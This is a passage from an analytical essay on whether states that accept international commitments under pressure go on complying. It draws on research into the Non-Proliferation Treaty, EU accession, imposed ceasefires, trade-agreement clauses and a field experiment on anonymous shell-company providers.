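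The estimated probability that a state was pursuing weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Over 1,000 country-years in each group, that would mean about 67 years of pursuit outside the treaty and 11 inside it, but far fewer programmes, because one programme can last for many years. Fuhrmann and Lupu also calculated that an unmeasured influence would have to affect both ratification and pursuit quite strongly to reverse the direction of the result.

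That is a bigger proportional difference than any study found for Article VIII. But the method may miss the most important preference here, which is whether a state wants nuclear weapons. Two states could have identical records on other treaties, yet one has secretly decided to build a bomb and stays out of the NPT for that reason, while the other has no such plan and joins. The method would match them and attribute their later difference to the treaty. The estimate also combines the treaty's own effect with that of any superpower threat that accompanied membership.

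### Whether statistics can identify the effect

Some analysts doubt that any such study can succeed. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* suggests that the treaty's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", a term from the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke. In that case, no analysis of the available data could answer it, however skilful.

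The argument distinguishes three kinds of member state. Some never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by joining. Others had meant to pursue them but joined because of pressure from allies, the offer of technology or fear of becoming outcasts, and then found a weapons programme too risky under inspection. In the third group, a new government with nuclear ambitions regretted its predecessor's decision to join but found withdrawal too conspicuous. All three appear in the data as members without nuclear weapons. The treaty has made a difference only in the second and third groups, and governments in those groups have reason to hide that it did.

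Governments choose whether to join, so researchers cannot separate the groups by assigning membership at random. They might instead look for something that pushed states into the treaty but did not otherwise influence their nuclear plans. Superpower pressure does not meet the second condition, because a patron that can force a client to sign can also force it to abandon a nuclear programme.

Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed 13 earlier quantitative studies of the treaty. Membership was associated with less proliferation in only six of them, and the other seven had mixed results or showed no significant relationship. Most of the studies drew on the same few weapons programmes, so they were not independent tests. Researchers also disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, and with so few cases, changing one or two dates can change a finding.

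CSIS nevertheless regards Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate as the most credible statistical answer so far, and that seems fair. The estimate makes it likely that the treaty restrained some states, but it cannot show how many of those had joined unwillingly, because none of these studies divides the treaty's members by their reason for joining.

### How one violation affects other members

Kaplow's study of the treaty's track record deals more directly with reluctant members, because it examines which members respond most when others cheat. He reasoned that a state gives up weapons on the understanding that others will do the same. If several members are found cheating, the bargain loses value, and a state that was barely willing to comply may stop.

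He counted a member as violating the treaty in any year in which it had a nuclear weapons programme, and left out the five recognised nuclear powers. He measured the track record as the number of violators in a given year minus the number three years earlier. An increase of one in this measure was associated with roughly double the odds that a member had a programme. A shift from a slightly improving record to a slightly worsening one raised the probability of having a programme by about 25 percentage points for the states most likely to seek weapons, but made hardly any difference for most members.

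As Kaplow describes the measure, it seems to include a state's own programme, which would make part of the relationship automatic. He avoided this in one check by counting only violations outside a state's own region, and the association remained. That check also makes it less likely that states were simply reacting to a newly threatening neighbour. However, other conditions changed along with the track record. In the early 1990s South Africa dismantled its arsenal, Argentina and Brazil ended their programmes, and no state started a new one during the decade. The Cold War had also just ended, which could account for much of this.

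The number of known violators had no significant effect on other states when few members allowed substantial inspections, but the effect could be large when a quarter or more did. Kaplow explains that a clean record is reassuring only if inspectors would probably have caught any cheating.

States that had to be pushed into the treaty are likely to be among those most interested in a bomb, and so among those most sensitive to cheating by others. If so, their compliance depends on one another's, and the discovery of one weapons programme could weaken compliance by several of them at once. Kaplow did not test this directly, because he measured a state's risk by its wealth, technology, conflicts and politics, and had no measure of how it came to join.

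### Which violators outsiders punish

The treaty has no penalties of its own, so other governments decide whom to punish. Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* examines how they choose. He scored each state's support for non-proliferation by which of 22 nuclear agreements it had joined, a method that resembles Lupu's. For pairs of states from 1957 to 2001 in which one had a nuclear weapon or a weapons programme, he recorded whether the other threatened or imposed sanctions on it, or considered attacking its nuclear facilities.

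Both responses were rare, with sanctions appearing in about 0.6% of the yearly observations and plans for attack in about 0.1%. Among pairs with a realistic chance of sanctions, moving from a low score to a high one lowered that chance by about nine percentage points. The equivalent fall for considering an attack was about ten points. Kaplow argues that this is because governments see a violator with a good record elsewhere as less dangerous and easier to persuade.

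NPT membership itself had the opposite association. With other factors held constant, the odds of sanctions were four to eight times as high for members as for non-members. This suggests that joining exposes a state to heavier punishment if it seeks a weapon, as the incentive condition requires. Results for attacks are less certain, because governments actually carried out too few for Kaplow to find any pattern in them.

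These results complicate any comparison of willing and pressured members. A state that joined the NPT under pressure and signed little else would have a low score, so outsiders would be more likely to punish it for cheating. If such states complied as often as willing ones, heavier policing could be the reason. An insincere government might also sign minor agreements to look trustworthy. Kaplow thinks few states join these agreements just for show, because most involve some expense and attract little outside pressure. That may change if governments learn that a good record leads to leniency.

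### The members that sought weapons

Kaplow counts 16 states outside the five recognised powers that have had an active nuclear weapons programme since 1968. Nine of them were members of the treaty for at least part of that time.

| Member | Joined | Programme while a member | Evidence on why it joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1969 | From the 1970s; exposed in 1991 | Bought Soviet arms, but its reason for joining is unclear |
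| Syria | 1969 | 2001 to 2007 | Bought Soviet arms, but its reason for joining is unclear |
| Iran | 1970 | 1970s, and again from the 1980s | An American ally at the time; no clear sign of a threat |
| Romania | 1970 | 1980s | A Soviet ally, but its reason for joining is unclear |
| Taiwan | 1970 | 1970s | Depended on American protection |
| Yugoslavia | 1970 | 1980s | Allied to neither superpower; reason unclear |
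| Libya | 1975 | Until 2003 | Wanted Soviet nuclear assistance |
| South Korea | 1975 | 1970s | American pressure |
| North Korea | 1985 | 1980s until it withdrew | Soviet pressure and an offer of reactors |

The programme dates come from Kaplow's data, and other researchers date some of the programmes differently. Iran has always denied seeking a weapon. There is reasonable evidence that pressure or a reward played a large part in the decision to join for four of the nine states (Taiwan, Libya, South Korea and North Korea), though it is weaker for Taiwan. The motives of the other five are uncertain, and classing them as pressured because they later cheated would make the argument circular.

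These cases differ more clearly in timing than in motive. Libya ratified the treaty in 1975, five years after it began its nuclear weapons programme. Syria joined in 1969 and began its programme in 2001 under a different ruler, so its reasons for joining can hardly explain the programme. Iran joined under the shah, and the revolution of 1979 replaced his government with one hostile to the United States.

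The table can't show whether pressured members tend to cheat without a count of the pressured members that complied. Some certainly did. West Germany had considered nuclear weapons and was the Soviet Union's main worry in the negotiations, but it ratified in 1975 and did not build any. Japan secretly studied the nuclear option and warned American officials that further tests by India or others might push it towards a bomb. It ratified in 1976, after concluding that American protection served it better, and reached a similar conclusion when it reviewed the question in 1994 and 1995. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory at independence. They gave them up and joined the treaty in the 1990s, after foreign governments had urged them to.

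Whether states that joined under pressure or for a reward violate the treaty more often than others depends on how many such states there are, and nobody has counted them all. Suppose the treaty has 190 members, and four of the nine violators joined for these reasons. If only 20 members did so, their violation rate is 20%, compared with 3% for the rest (5 of 170). If 80 did, the rates are 5% and 4.5%, and motive hardly matters. The table is compatible with both totals.

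Even a full count would need to account for which states were pressured. The superpowers pressed hardest on states that had enemies and the industry to build a bomb, and those states would have been more likely to seek weapons regardless of how they joined. A fair study would record every documented threat or promise made before each ratification, then compare pressured and willing members with similar capabilities and rivals.

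Such a study would also have to decide what counts as failure. Of the nine violators, only North Korea built a bomb, and it tested its first in 2006, after leaving the treaty. Taiwan, South Korea and Libya each gave up their programmes under strong outside pressure. In a count of violations, these three look the same as North Korea, although the difference is crucial for a treaty meant to prevent new nuclear powers.

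### The treaty in 2026

Members review the treaty about every five years and try to agree on a final document. They failed to do so in 2015 and 2022, so their last agreed document before the conference scheduled for spring 2026 dated from 2010. These failures are an imperfect guide to compliance, because most of the disputes concern disarmament by the nuclear powers or regional conflicts, and analysts have repeatedly predicted the treaty's collapse since the 1970s.

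The loss of cooperation between the treaty's sponsors is a more direct danger. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues that the arms race among the United States, Russia and China encourages other states to seek their own weapons and weakens the tools that used to stop them. If Coe and Vaynman are right that the superpowers had to collude to coerce the few states determined to get nuclear weapons, those states' restraint is now the least secure. However, as CSIS points out, the treaty has outlasted the Cold War by three decades, and members extended it indefinitely in 1995, so it probably never depended on superpower collusion alone.

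Iran is the hardest current case. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in later that month, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with inspectors. Other reluctant members could conclude from the attacks that cheating is severely punished. They could also note that Iran was bombed while still a member, whereas North Korea left the treaty, tested a weapon and has not been attacked.

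## Compliance after the pressure ends

The superpowers' pressure on members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty rose and fell but never stopped, so the treaty's record cannot show how reluctant members behave without it. The incentive condition implies that reluctant members will comply less once outsiders lose their leverage, unless something replaces it. Entry to the European Union (EU) offers a good test, because membership is the largest reward the EU can give a state, and it stops being an incentive on a known date.

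### Joining the European Union

A candidate for EU membership must adopt the EU's existing law, which it had no say in writing and which covers subjects from animal welfare to working hours. Eight post-communist countries joined in 2004 along with Cyprus and Malta, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. In the years before they joined, the European Commission, the EU's executive, regularly reported on each candidate's progress, and a country that fell behind risked being kept out.

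The EU has no power to expel a state once it has joined. The Commission can start an infringement procedure against it. The Commission first writes to the government, then issues a formal finding of a violation, called a reasoned opinion, and finally refers the case to the EU's Court of Justice. The court can impose fines, but few disputes get that far. In 2025, the Commission opened 552 procedures and made 71 referrals to the court, 20 of them with a request for fines, according to Eunews (2026).

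*After conditionality* (Sedelmeier, 2008) found that in the four years after the new members joined the EU in 2004, virtually all of them complied better than virtually all the old members, even though compliance should have fallen once the pressure ended. A later conference paper, *Post-Accession Compliance in the Enlarged European Union* (Sedelmeier, 2009), tested two ways in which the old pressure might have lasted.

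One possible explanation for the new members' continued compliance is that they had passed most of the required laws before entry and found it troublesome to repeal them. Directives are EU laws that each state has to write into its own law. If the explanation were right, the new members' violations should have been concentrated among directives with deadlines after entry. But these directives accounted for an average of 48% of infringement decisions in both the eight post-communist members and the fifteen old ones between 2005 and 2009.

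The other was a clause in the accession treaty that let the Commission take special measures against a new member that seriously disrupted the EU's internal market. It expired in May 2007. In 2007–09 the annual number of reasoned opinions averaged 58% of its 2005–06 level in the old members and 79% in the post-communist ones, though in Poland it rose by 38%. Sedelmeier concludes that the clause does not explain the good record, because compliance did not generally worsen after it expired. However, the new members improved less than the old, which would also be expected if the clause had deterred violations, although they had fewer violations to remove.

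Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017), in *Larger and more law abiding?*, extended the comparison to four rounds of enlargement, using reasoned opinions from 1978 to 2015. Raw totals would have been misleading because the amount of EU law grew more than tenfold, so they compared the new members' average each year with the median for existing members.

| Enlargement | New members | Conditions at entry | Reasoned opinions compared with older members |
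|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Britain, Denmark, Ireland | Efficient administrations; publics mostly sceptical of the EU | Fewer |
| 1981–86 | Greece, Portugal, Spain | Weak administrations; publics in favour | More than twice as many by the sixth year |
| 1995 | Austria, Finland, Sweden | Efficient administrations; publics mostly sceptical | Fewer |
| 2004–07 | Ten post-communist states, Cyprus, Malta | Mostly weak administrations; publics in favour; strict conditions before entry | Fewer |

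A state's motive for joining does not predict these results well. Most of the states that joined in 1973 and 1995 wanted economic benefits and had reservations about political union, yet they complied better than the older members. Greece, Portugal and Spain complied worse, although they were more enthusiastic about joining. In some of Börzel and Sedelmeier's statistical models, public support for membership was even associated with more violations. The northern states were richer and had more efficient ministries, which probably explains much of this pattern.

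Those advantages cannot explain the record of the post-communist members, which were poorer than the southern ones and had similarly weak administrations. Börzel and Sedelmeier attribute that record to the conditionality these states went through before entry, but their statistical support is mixed. Conditionality had no significant effect in one model. In another, it had a significant effect only when they adjusted for wealth instead of administrative quality, and in the third, it had a significant effect with either adjustment. The conditionality variable only marks which states went through the process, so it would also pick up anything else they had in common.

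EU pressure on candidate states might still improve their compliance after they join, for two reasons. Candidates built specialised offices to turn large amounts of EU law into national law quickly, and these offices remained after entry. Years of monitoring may also have taught officials to see compliance as the mark of a deserving member. Specialised offices could help any state that joined under pressure to comply, but the wish to be a good member matters only to governments that value belonging.

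The division between old and new members has since blurred. In the European Commission's latest single market scoreboard, Spain had the most pending infringement cases (48), followed by Italy (44), Hungary (41), Poland (38) and Greece (35). Latvia and Lithuania had few. The Commission also lists nine states with both many late laws and many incorrect ones. Six are among the 14 remaining older members, and three among the 13 that joined in or after 2004.

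### Laws adopted but not applied

Infringement figures include only violations the Commission knows about, and the Commission relies heavily on complaints from citizens and businesses. A government could pass the right laws, fail to enforce them, and still keep a good record.

*Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (2008), by Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib, examines how the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia complied with three EU directives, one on working time and two on discrimination at work. It draws on interviews with officials and discussions with people the laws affected. All four countries adopted the working-time rules on time and essentially correctly, and three of the four largely did the same with the discrimination rules. Hungary and Slovenia went well beyond what the EU required. The four did considerably better than the older member states at writing the directives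 into national law.

Workplaces changed much less. Hospital staff worked far beyond the legal limits, and some employers avoided hiring young women in case they became pregnant. Employees seldom sued, because many did not know their rights or feared for their jobs. In the Czech Republic, a first court ruling could take three years. Unions were too weak to help much, with only 17% of employees in Hungary and 22% in the Czech Republic as members. Labour inspectors spent most of their time on safety and undeclared work. Falkner and Treib call this pattern a "world of dead letters" and also place Ireland and Italy in it.

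Little of this looks like deliberate cheating. Many employees worked illegal overtime because they needed the money. Falkner and Treib also did not find governments taking revenge for the EU's pressure after joining. The Czech government kept trying after entry to pass a general law against discrimination, until parliament rejected it in 2006. However, most of the deadlines fell before entry, so Falkner and Treib had few opportunities to observe behaviour that began afterwards.

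Later research suggests the problem is narrower than the phrase implies. Börzel and Sedelmeier cite a study by Asya Zhelyazkova and colleagues on how states applied 24 directives in four policy areas. Gaps between law and practice were no more common in new members than in old ones, except in social policy, the area Falkner and Treib had studied. The gap may be especially wide there because enforcement depends on individual workers confronting their employers.

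### Democracy and corruption after entry

The EU also required its candidates to hold fair elections, keep their courts independent and act against corruption. Once a country has joined, the EU has much less power to enforce these requirements than to enforce its detailed market rules. *Why No Backsliding?* (Levitz and Pop-Eleches, 2010) examines yearly changes in democracy and governance ratings in 28 post-communist countries from 1990 to 2007. It compares EU members and candidates with the rest, adjusting for differences such as urbanisation, religion and earlier progress.

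Levitz and Pop-Eleches describe the new members as "coasting along" after joining. These countries still improved faster in political rights, elections, government effectiveness and control of corruption than countries with no prospect of membership. Their progress slowed, and politics may have become less stable, but there was no general reversal.

They argue that other influences partly replaced the promise of EU membership. Countries that received more EU aid improved more in government effectiveness, and those that traded more with the EU made more progress against corruption. More foreign travel was also associated with faster improvement. In a 2008 survey of 1,200 Bulgarians, people with more experience of the West saw their officials as no more corrupt than other respondents did, but were less satisfied with the government's efforts against corruption.

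Screening could also explain the lack of backsliding. The EU chose candidates that were already likely to reform, and when Levitz and Pop-Eleches accounted for this, the estimated effect of conditionality before entry became much weaker. If the EU pushed these countries only slightly further than they would have gone anyway, they would have had little to reverse.

Their data also covered no more than the first four years of membership. In *Preventing Backsliding in Post-Communist Europe* (2016), Mert Kartal used data up to 2012 from 27 post-communist countries and found that the vast majority of those in the EU had substantial reversals in controlling corruption. The longer record deserves more weight on corruption, and it supports the prediction that conduct worsens after leverage is lost.

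### Hungary and Poland

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026 and weakened its courts, media and other checks on his power. The Law and Justice party also weakened Poland's courts between 2015 and 2023. The EU can suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously violates its values, but all the other members must first agree that the violation exists. Hungary and Poland each promised to block such a finding against the other.

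Börzel and Sedelmeier see no contradiction between this and good compliance with ordinary EU law, because an illiberal government can exploit the weak sanctions on democracy while obeying other rules to keep the benefits of membership. Hungary's later record casts some doubt on their argument. Hungary had one of the lowest totals of infringement decisions in 2005–09, before Orbán took office, but now has one of the highest numbers of pending single-market cases. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough.

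In 2022 the EU turned to financial pressure, suspending €6.3 billion of Hungary's cohesion funds, which support poorer regions, and withholding pandemic recovery money. The freeze had some effect on Orbán. A year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (2026), the Commission found enough reform to release about $12.1 billion. The release came the day before a summit at which other leaders did not want Hungary to block membership talks with Ukraine. A member state, unlike a candidate, can use its veto to bargain.

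Most of the remaining money stayed frozen until Péter Magyar, who had campaigned on recovering it, defeated Orbán in April 2026. *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress* (Pala, 2026) describes an agreement under which Hungary would receive €10 billion in recovery money and €4.2 billion in cohesion funds. In return, Hungary agreed to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, tighten its procurement rules and phase out certain trusts. The previous government had used these trusts to take control of public institutions such as universities, according to *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria* (Antena 3).

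By 20 November 2026, the European Commission had accepted 126 of the 127 measures tied to Hungary's recovery money (Ion, *Ungaria, la un pas să primească 10 miliarde de euro din PNRR*, 2026). Member governments still had to approve the payment, and another €2.2 billion remained blocked over academic freedom and the rights of sexual minorities (Таралеж, *Европейската комисия одобри отпускането на близо 10 млрд. евро за Унгария*, 2026).

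The EU's funding freeze did not persuade Orbán to give up control of the institutions that helped keep him in power. It may have contributed to his defeat by hurting a stagnant economy and letting his opponent promise to recover the money, but corruption and sixteen years under one government also gave voters reasons to reject him. Magyar's government wanted many of the reforms anyway, so the speed of its reforms is weak evidence of whether withholding money can move an unwilling government. A better test will be whether the reforms last after the EU has paid and has less left to withhold.

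Poland shows the risk of releasing funds before reforms are enacted. In February 2024, after Law and Justice lost power, the European Commission unlocked up to €137 billion, largely because of a reform plan, although Poland's president could still veto the necessary laws. *European Commission's Rule of Law Report 2025 Gap Analysis* (2025), by the campaign group Liberties, lists Poland among nine states that each still had to carry out between five and eight of the Commission's rule-of-law recommendations. The list also includes Germany and Ireland, so such backlogs also occur in states that did not have to reform under pressure.

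### Ceasefires that outsiders force

The EU remains closely involved with its members after they join, but powers that stop other countries' wars often turn their attention elsewhere. In *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen studied what happens to ceasefires reached under outside pressure. For about fifty ceasefires between states since the Second World War, they recorded whether outsiders had put significant pressure on the two sides to stop fighting. They then estimated the risk of war resuming at each point, given that peace had lasted until then.

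Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires reached under outside pressure were significantly more likely to fail, even when they accounted for what the agreements contained. They argue that each side learns from fighting what it could gain by continuing. If outsiders interrupt a war before the two sides agree on what each could gain, or impose terms that do not reflect it, one side will have reason to resume fighting.

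Suppose two states are fighting over territory worth 100. Both know that if the war continued, the stronger state would end up with 70 and each side would lose another 10. The stronger state therefore expects a net gain of 60 from fighting. An outside power imposes an equal split and threatens a penalty of 15 for breaking it. The stronger state accepts, because 50 is better than the 45 it would now get by fighting. When the outside power loses interest, the penalty disappears and fighting is again worth 60, so the war resumes.

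The Suez crisis of 1956 followed a similar course, though over a longer period. American pressure made Israel withdraw from Egypt's Sinai peninsula, and a United Nations force stood between the two armies. Egypt demanded the force's removal in May 1967, and the two countries were at war by June.

Werner and Yuen measured pressure only when the ceasefire began, so they could not show that peace failed because the outsiders had left. Outsiders may also intervene most in wars that are likely to recur anyway. Kyle Beardsley paid more attention to timing in *Agreement without Peace?* (2008), a study of mediation in international crises. He found that mediation reduced the risk of renewed conflict at first but that the benefit wore off, especially if the mediator had used its own leverage to secure the agreement. This is closer to the expected pattern, although mediators also choose which crises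 to enter.

Stephen Quackenbush and Jerome Venteicher appear to contradict these results in *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict* (2008). They examined military disputes between pairs of states since 1816 and found that imposed settlements led to more lasting peace than negotiated ones. But in their data, one of the disputants, usually the victor, imposed the settlement, rather than an outsider.

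In the invented war, a victor's settlement would give the stronger state 70 and the weaker one 30. Neither would want to resume fighting, which would leave them with 60 and 20. The victor also usually stays next door and can punish a violation. A settlement imposed by force can therefore last without goodwill, as long as the balance of power behind it does. When the loser recovers its strength, the settlement may become as fragile as one imposed by an outsider.

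### Trade agreements that keep the leverage

Some trade agreements are designed to maintain leverage by making market access depend on respect for human rights or labour standards. In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton studied whether such clauses reduced killings, torture and political imprisonment by governments, using data on up to 177 countries from 1972 to 2002. She distinguished agreements with hard standards, which tie trade benefits to conduct, from those that merely declare support for human rights.

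Governments in agreements with hard standards became less repressive, while soft standards and ordinary human rights treaties made little difference. Hafner-Burton concluded that most repressive governments change because they will lose something if they commit violations, not because an agreement has changed their minds. The incentive condition predicts this for a state that joined for market access and can still lose it.

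Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt challenged the result in *The Impact of Preferential Trade Agreements on Governmental Repression Revisited* (2013). They suspected that governments accept hard standards when they already expect to meet them. After matching members with similar non-members, they found that the agreements led to no clear improvement, and concluded that selection explained the earlier result.

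Moonhawk Kim's *Ex Ante Due Diligence* (2012) suggests how both could be partly right. Kim argued that countries hoping for a trade agreement with the United States improve their labour rights before signing, because American politicians can reject a partner with a bad record. His data on labour rights supported this. The United States has the most leverage before it signs, as the EU does before a candidate joins.

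Matching can mislead when a country reforms before signing. A country might score 40 out of 100 for labour rights, raise its score to 60 to win an agreement, and stay at 60 afterwards. If a researcher matches it, in the year before signing, with a country that has scored 60 for decades and stays there, the estimated effect of the agreement is zero, even though the prospect of signing raised the first country's score by 20 points. Simmons and Hopkins made a similar argument about the IMF. Without evidence of why a real country reformed, however, its early improvement could equally be selection, meaning that it reformed for other reasons and was then more likely to sign.

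A clause also maintains leverage only if the partner can use it. The United States brought its first labour case under a trade agreement, against Guatemala, and lost in 2017 after years of proceedings. The arbitrators accepted that Guatemala had failed to enforce some of its labour laws, but ruled that the United States had not proved an effect on trade between the two countries, as the agreement required. The threat of losing trade benefits is a weak deterrent if the exporting country knows that its partner will struggle to prove a violation.

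### Members that refused to break a commitment

In its campaign against the International Criminal Court, the United States wanted member states to act against a commitment they had already made. A 2002 law allowed it to cut military aid to members that would not promise to shield Americans from the court, and in July 2003 it suspended such aid to 35 countries. About a hundred governments, including many members of the court, eventually made this promise.

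Some of the governments that held out valued the court and did not want to weaken it. In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), Judith Kelley argues that members that refused also cared about keeping their word. She interprets the link between refusal and a strong rule of law at home as a sign of this.

Other pressures make some of the refusals harder to interpret. Estonia was about to join the EU, which opposed the American campaign and criticized Romania, another candidate, for signing. Australia was exempt from the cuts in military aid because it was a close American ally. Costa Rica is a stronger example, because it had no such exemption and no prospect of EU membership.

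### Why some commitments outlast the pressure

The EU required candidates to reduce corruption and protect minorities, but it had little power to enforce either reform after entry. According to LSE (2020), most Central and East European members reversed their progress on corruption, while protection for minorities proved more durable. Parties that supported minority rights, such as those of the Hungarians in Romania and Slovakia, had organised voters and an obvious interest in the laws, and they kept pressing governments for reform after entry. Few parties have a similar interest in clean government, and the officials who would have to enforce rules against corruption may profit from breaking them.

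The comparison supports the view that commitments last when they create or strengthen a group at home that will defend them. This view also fits the social policy laws that remained dead letters, where workers had new rights but lacked unions or courts that could enforce them. Commitments can last even if the government joined insincerely, but only in a political system where such groups can win, which is why Orbán's control over courts and media was so damaging.

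How much a commitment threatens those in power probably matters just as much. Most EU market rules require some money and administrative effort, and specialised offices can apply them routinely. A commitment to judicial independence is more threatening, because independent judges and prosecutors could put a government's leaders in prison. Withholding funds may be enough to get a government to apply the market rules, but it is a weak incentive for a leader who fears losing office or going to jail.

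In many cases where compliance lasted, outsiders also kept some leverage. New EU members went on receiving aid and market access, and a victorious army remained near the border. Financial blacklists work the same way, because a country that stops complying can be put back on the list. EU entry therefore tests how a state behaves when its largest incentive ends but several others continue. None of these studies identifies a state that joined unwillingly and kept meeting burdensome obligations once it had no penalty to fear, no benefit to lose, and no one at home insisting on compliance.

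## Experiments on pressure and rule-following

Comparing the EU's new and old members does not isolate the effect of pressure, because the two groups also differed in other ways. Researchers cannot randomly assign states to join a treaty under threat, so they use experiments on companies, students and the public to test individual steps in the argument.

### Asking for an untraceable company

The largest of these experiments tests the link between a government's commitment and the conduct of the private firms that must carry it out. It concerns shell companies, which do no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. Most are legal, but one with an untraceable owner is very useful for laundering money or paying bribes.

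The rule against untraceable companies comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. More than 180 countries have committed to its standards, which are recommendations rather than a treaty, although some United Nations conventions have since incorporated them. Under these standards, governments must be able to find out who really owns a company. In practice, governments depend on corporate service providers, the firms that form and sell shell companies, to ask each customer for certified proof of identity.

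*Global Shell Games*, a report by Findley, Nielson and Sharman that preceded their 2014 book of the same name, tested whether providers did so. The researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 email requests to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Of these, 1,785 were in the United States, 444 in other members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in developing countries. Each consultant said he wanted a company to reduce his taxes and limit his liability, and stressed confidentiality. In nearly all the emails, the researchers asked which identity documents the provider required.

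In 48% of replies, the provider did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% the provider asked for none at all. Compliance was especially poor in a separate sample of 1,722 American firms, where only ten replies to about 3,000 requests met the international standard. Some providers said they needed only a name for the new company.

The providers did not know anyone was studying them, so their answers are better evidence than a survey would be. A university ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers estimated that a reply took three to five minutes. They stopped before buying anything, but in an earlier study Sharman had pursued 45 firms to the final step and found that none changed its requirements. The sample came mainly from internet searches because no complete list of providers exists, so it may have missed the most secretive firms and made compliance look better than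 it was.

### What warnings and bribes changed

The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random, so differences in the replies should reflect the wording rather than the kind of firm that received it. The neutral version came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions mentioned the FATF rule, warned of penalties for breaking it or offered extra money for confidentiality. In two more, the customer's background suggested a risk of corruption (government procurement in a country such as Uzbekistan) or of terrorist financing (work for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia).

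| Email, international sample | Requests | Provider demanded certified identification | Provider demanded none | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,118 | 18.9% | 8.7% | 44.9% |
| Mentioned the FATF rule | 391 | 16.9% | 9.0% | 48.6% |
| Mentioned the rule and penalties | 383 | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Offered extra money | 381 | 14.2% | 6.0% | 49.9% |
| Suggested corruption | 429 | 15.2% | 8.9% | 53.6% |
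| Suggested terrorism | 425 | 15.3% | 5.4% | 58.1% |

The remaining providers refused the business or asked for weaker identification. Telling providers about the rule did not make them significantly more likely to follow it, and neither did mentioning penalties. Offering extra money significantly reduced demands for certified identification. Hinting at terrorism made an untraceable company harder to get, mostly because fewer providers replied.

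These results count against the idea that firms break the rule because they do not know it. About 70% of the firms in a follow-up survey were unaware of the international standards, but telling firms about them made little difference to compliance. This is a problem for the managerial theory of compliance, at least as applied to firms. The test is not conclusive, because a customer's email is an unusual way to learn the law, and a provider may not have believed it.

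One warning did reduce the share of American firms that offered a company without identification. When the email said that the Internal Revenue Service, the national tax authority, enforced the identification rule, the share fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Sharman (2014), in *Global Shell Games*, a blog post about the experiment, notes that the claim was false. The result fits the incentive condition, because an American firm has reason to fear the tax authority, whereas the FATF cannot punish a firm directly. However, the warning led more firms to ignore the email rather than to ask for more documents.

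Non-replies are hard to interpret throughout the experiment. A provider may deliberately ignore a suspicious customer, which has the same result as a refusal, or it may just be busy. The researchers sent the firms that had not replied a harmless message asking whether they were still in business, and over 90% ignored that too. Most non-replies therefore had little to do with risk, although the differences in reply rates between versions of the email probably did.

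### Why tax havens complied more

Providers in tax havens followed the rules much more often than those in rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed requests from the same project to 1,639 providers in 176 countries. The first three columns of figures below come from this study, and the last from the original report.

| Providers in | No reply | Demanded certified photo identification | Demanded no photo identification | Average requests needed to find an untraceable company |
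|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 33.5% | 36.5% | 4.8% | 25.2 |
| OECD countries | 46.6% | 13.3% | 13.1% | 7.8 |
| Developing countries | 55.5% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 12 |

The gap between tax havens and other countries remains whether or not non-replies are counted. Among providers that replied, about 55% in tax havens demanded certified identification, compared with 25% in OECD countries and 22% in developing ones. Providers in developing countries waived identification less often than those in OECD countries but also demanded certified identification less often, so which group did better depends on the measure.

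The tax havens are the closest thing in this experiment to members that joined under pressure. Many of them earned money by selling secrecy, and rich states pressed them harder than anyone else to give it up. Yet no provider in the Cayman Islands, Jersey or the Bahamas offered an untraceable company, while Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, which belonged to the group that had written the rules, ranked near the bottom for compliance. This suggests that reluctance to accept a rule is not a good predictor of breaking it.

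The timing also suggests that pressure mattered. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the experiment with a record of financial laws in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. In 2000 most tax havens had weaker laws than the large economies. By 2010, after years of pressure, many had stricter ones. The paper calls it "probably true" that this pressure caused much of the progress. The researchers could not establish this more firmly because nobody had run the experiment before the pressure began, and they could not assign pressure at random.

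Regulation is the most obvious alternative to pressure as an explanation. Zimmerman concludes in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary of the experiment, that compliance is highest where governments regulate and audit providers. Many countries, including the United States at the time, did not even license them. If the havens regulated their providers to escape a blacklist, then the pressure worked through regulation, so regulation is a competing explanation only if they would have regulated anyway.

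The kind of business may also matter. A provider in the Cayman Islands depends on foreign customers and probably has a standard list of documents to send them, whereas many American providers deal only with local clients. A haven also has more to lose from a scandal, because company formation is a large part of its economy. The American government supported the FATF rules, but the individual states controlled company formation. The poor American record may therefore be due more to federalism than to insincerity in Washington, though that does not explain Britain's.

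Haven providers also reacted differently from those in OECD countries when the customer mentioned penalties. In havens, the share demanding certified identification fell from 39.8% to 23.6%, while the share that did not reply rose from 34.8% to 45.3%. Allred and colleagues infer that firms that would otherwise have complied ignored the customer instead. Firms in OECD countries showed no significant reaction. Haven firms may have learned to fear punishment, or they may only have been better at recognising a bad client, since the email about penalties also hinted that the customer wanted to avoid disclosing his identity.

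### Blacklists and laws adopted for show

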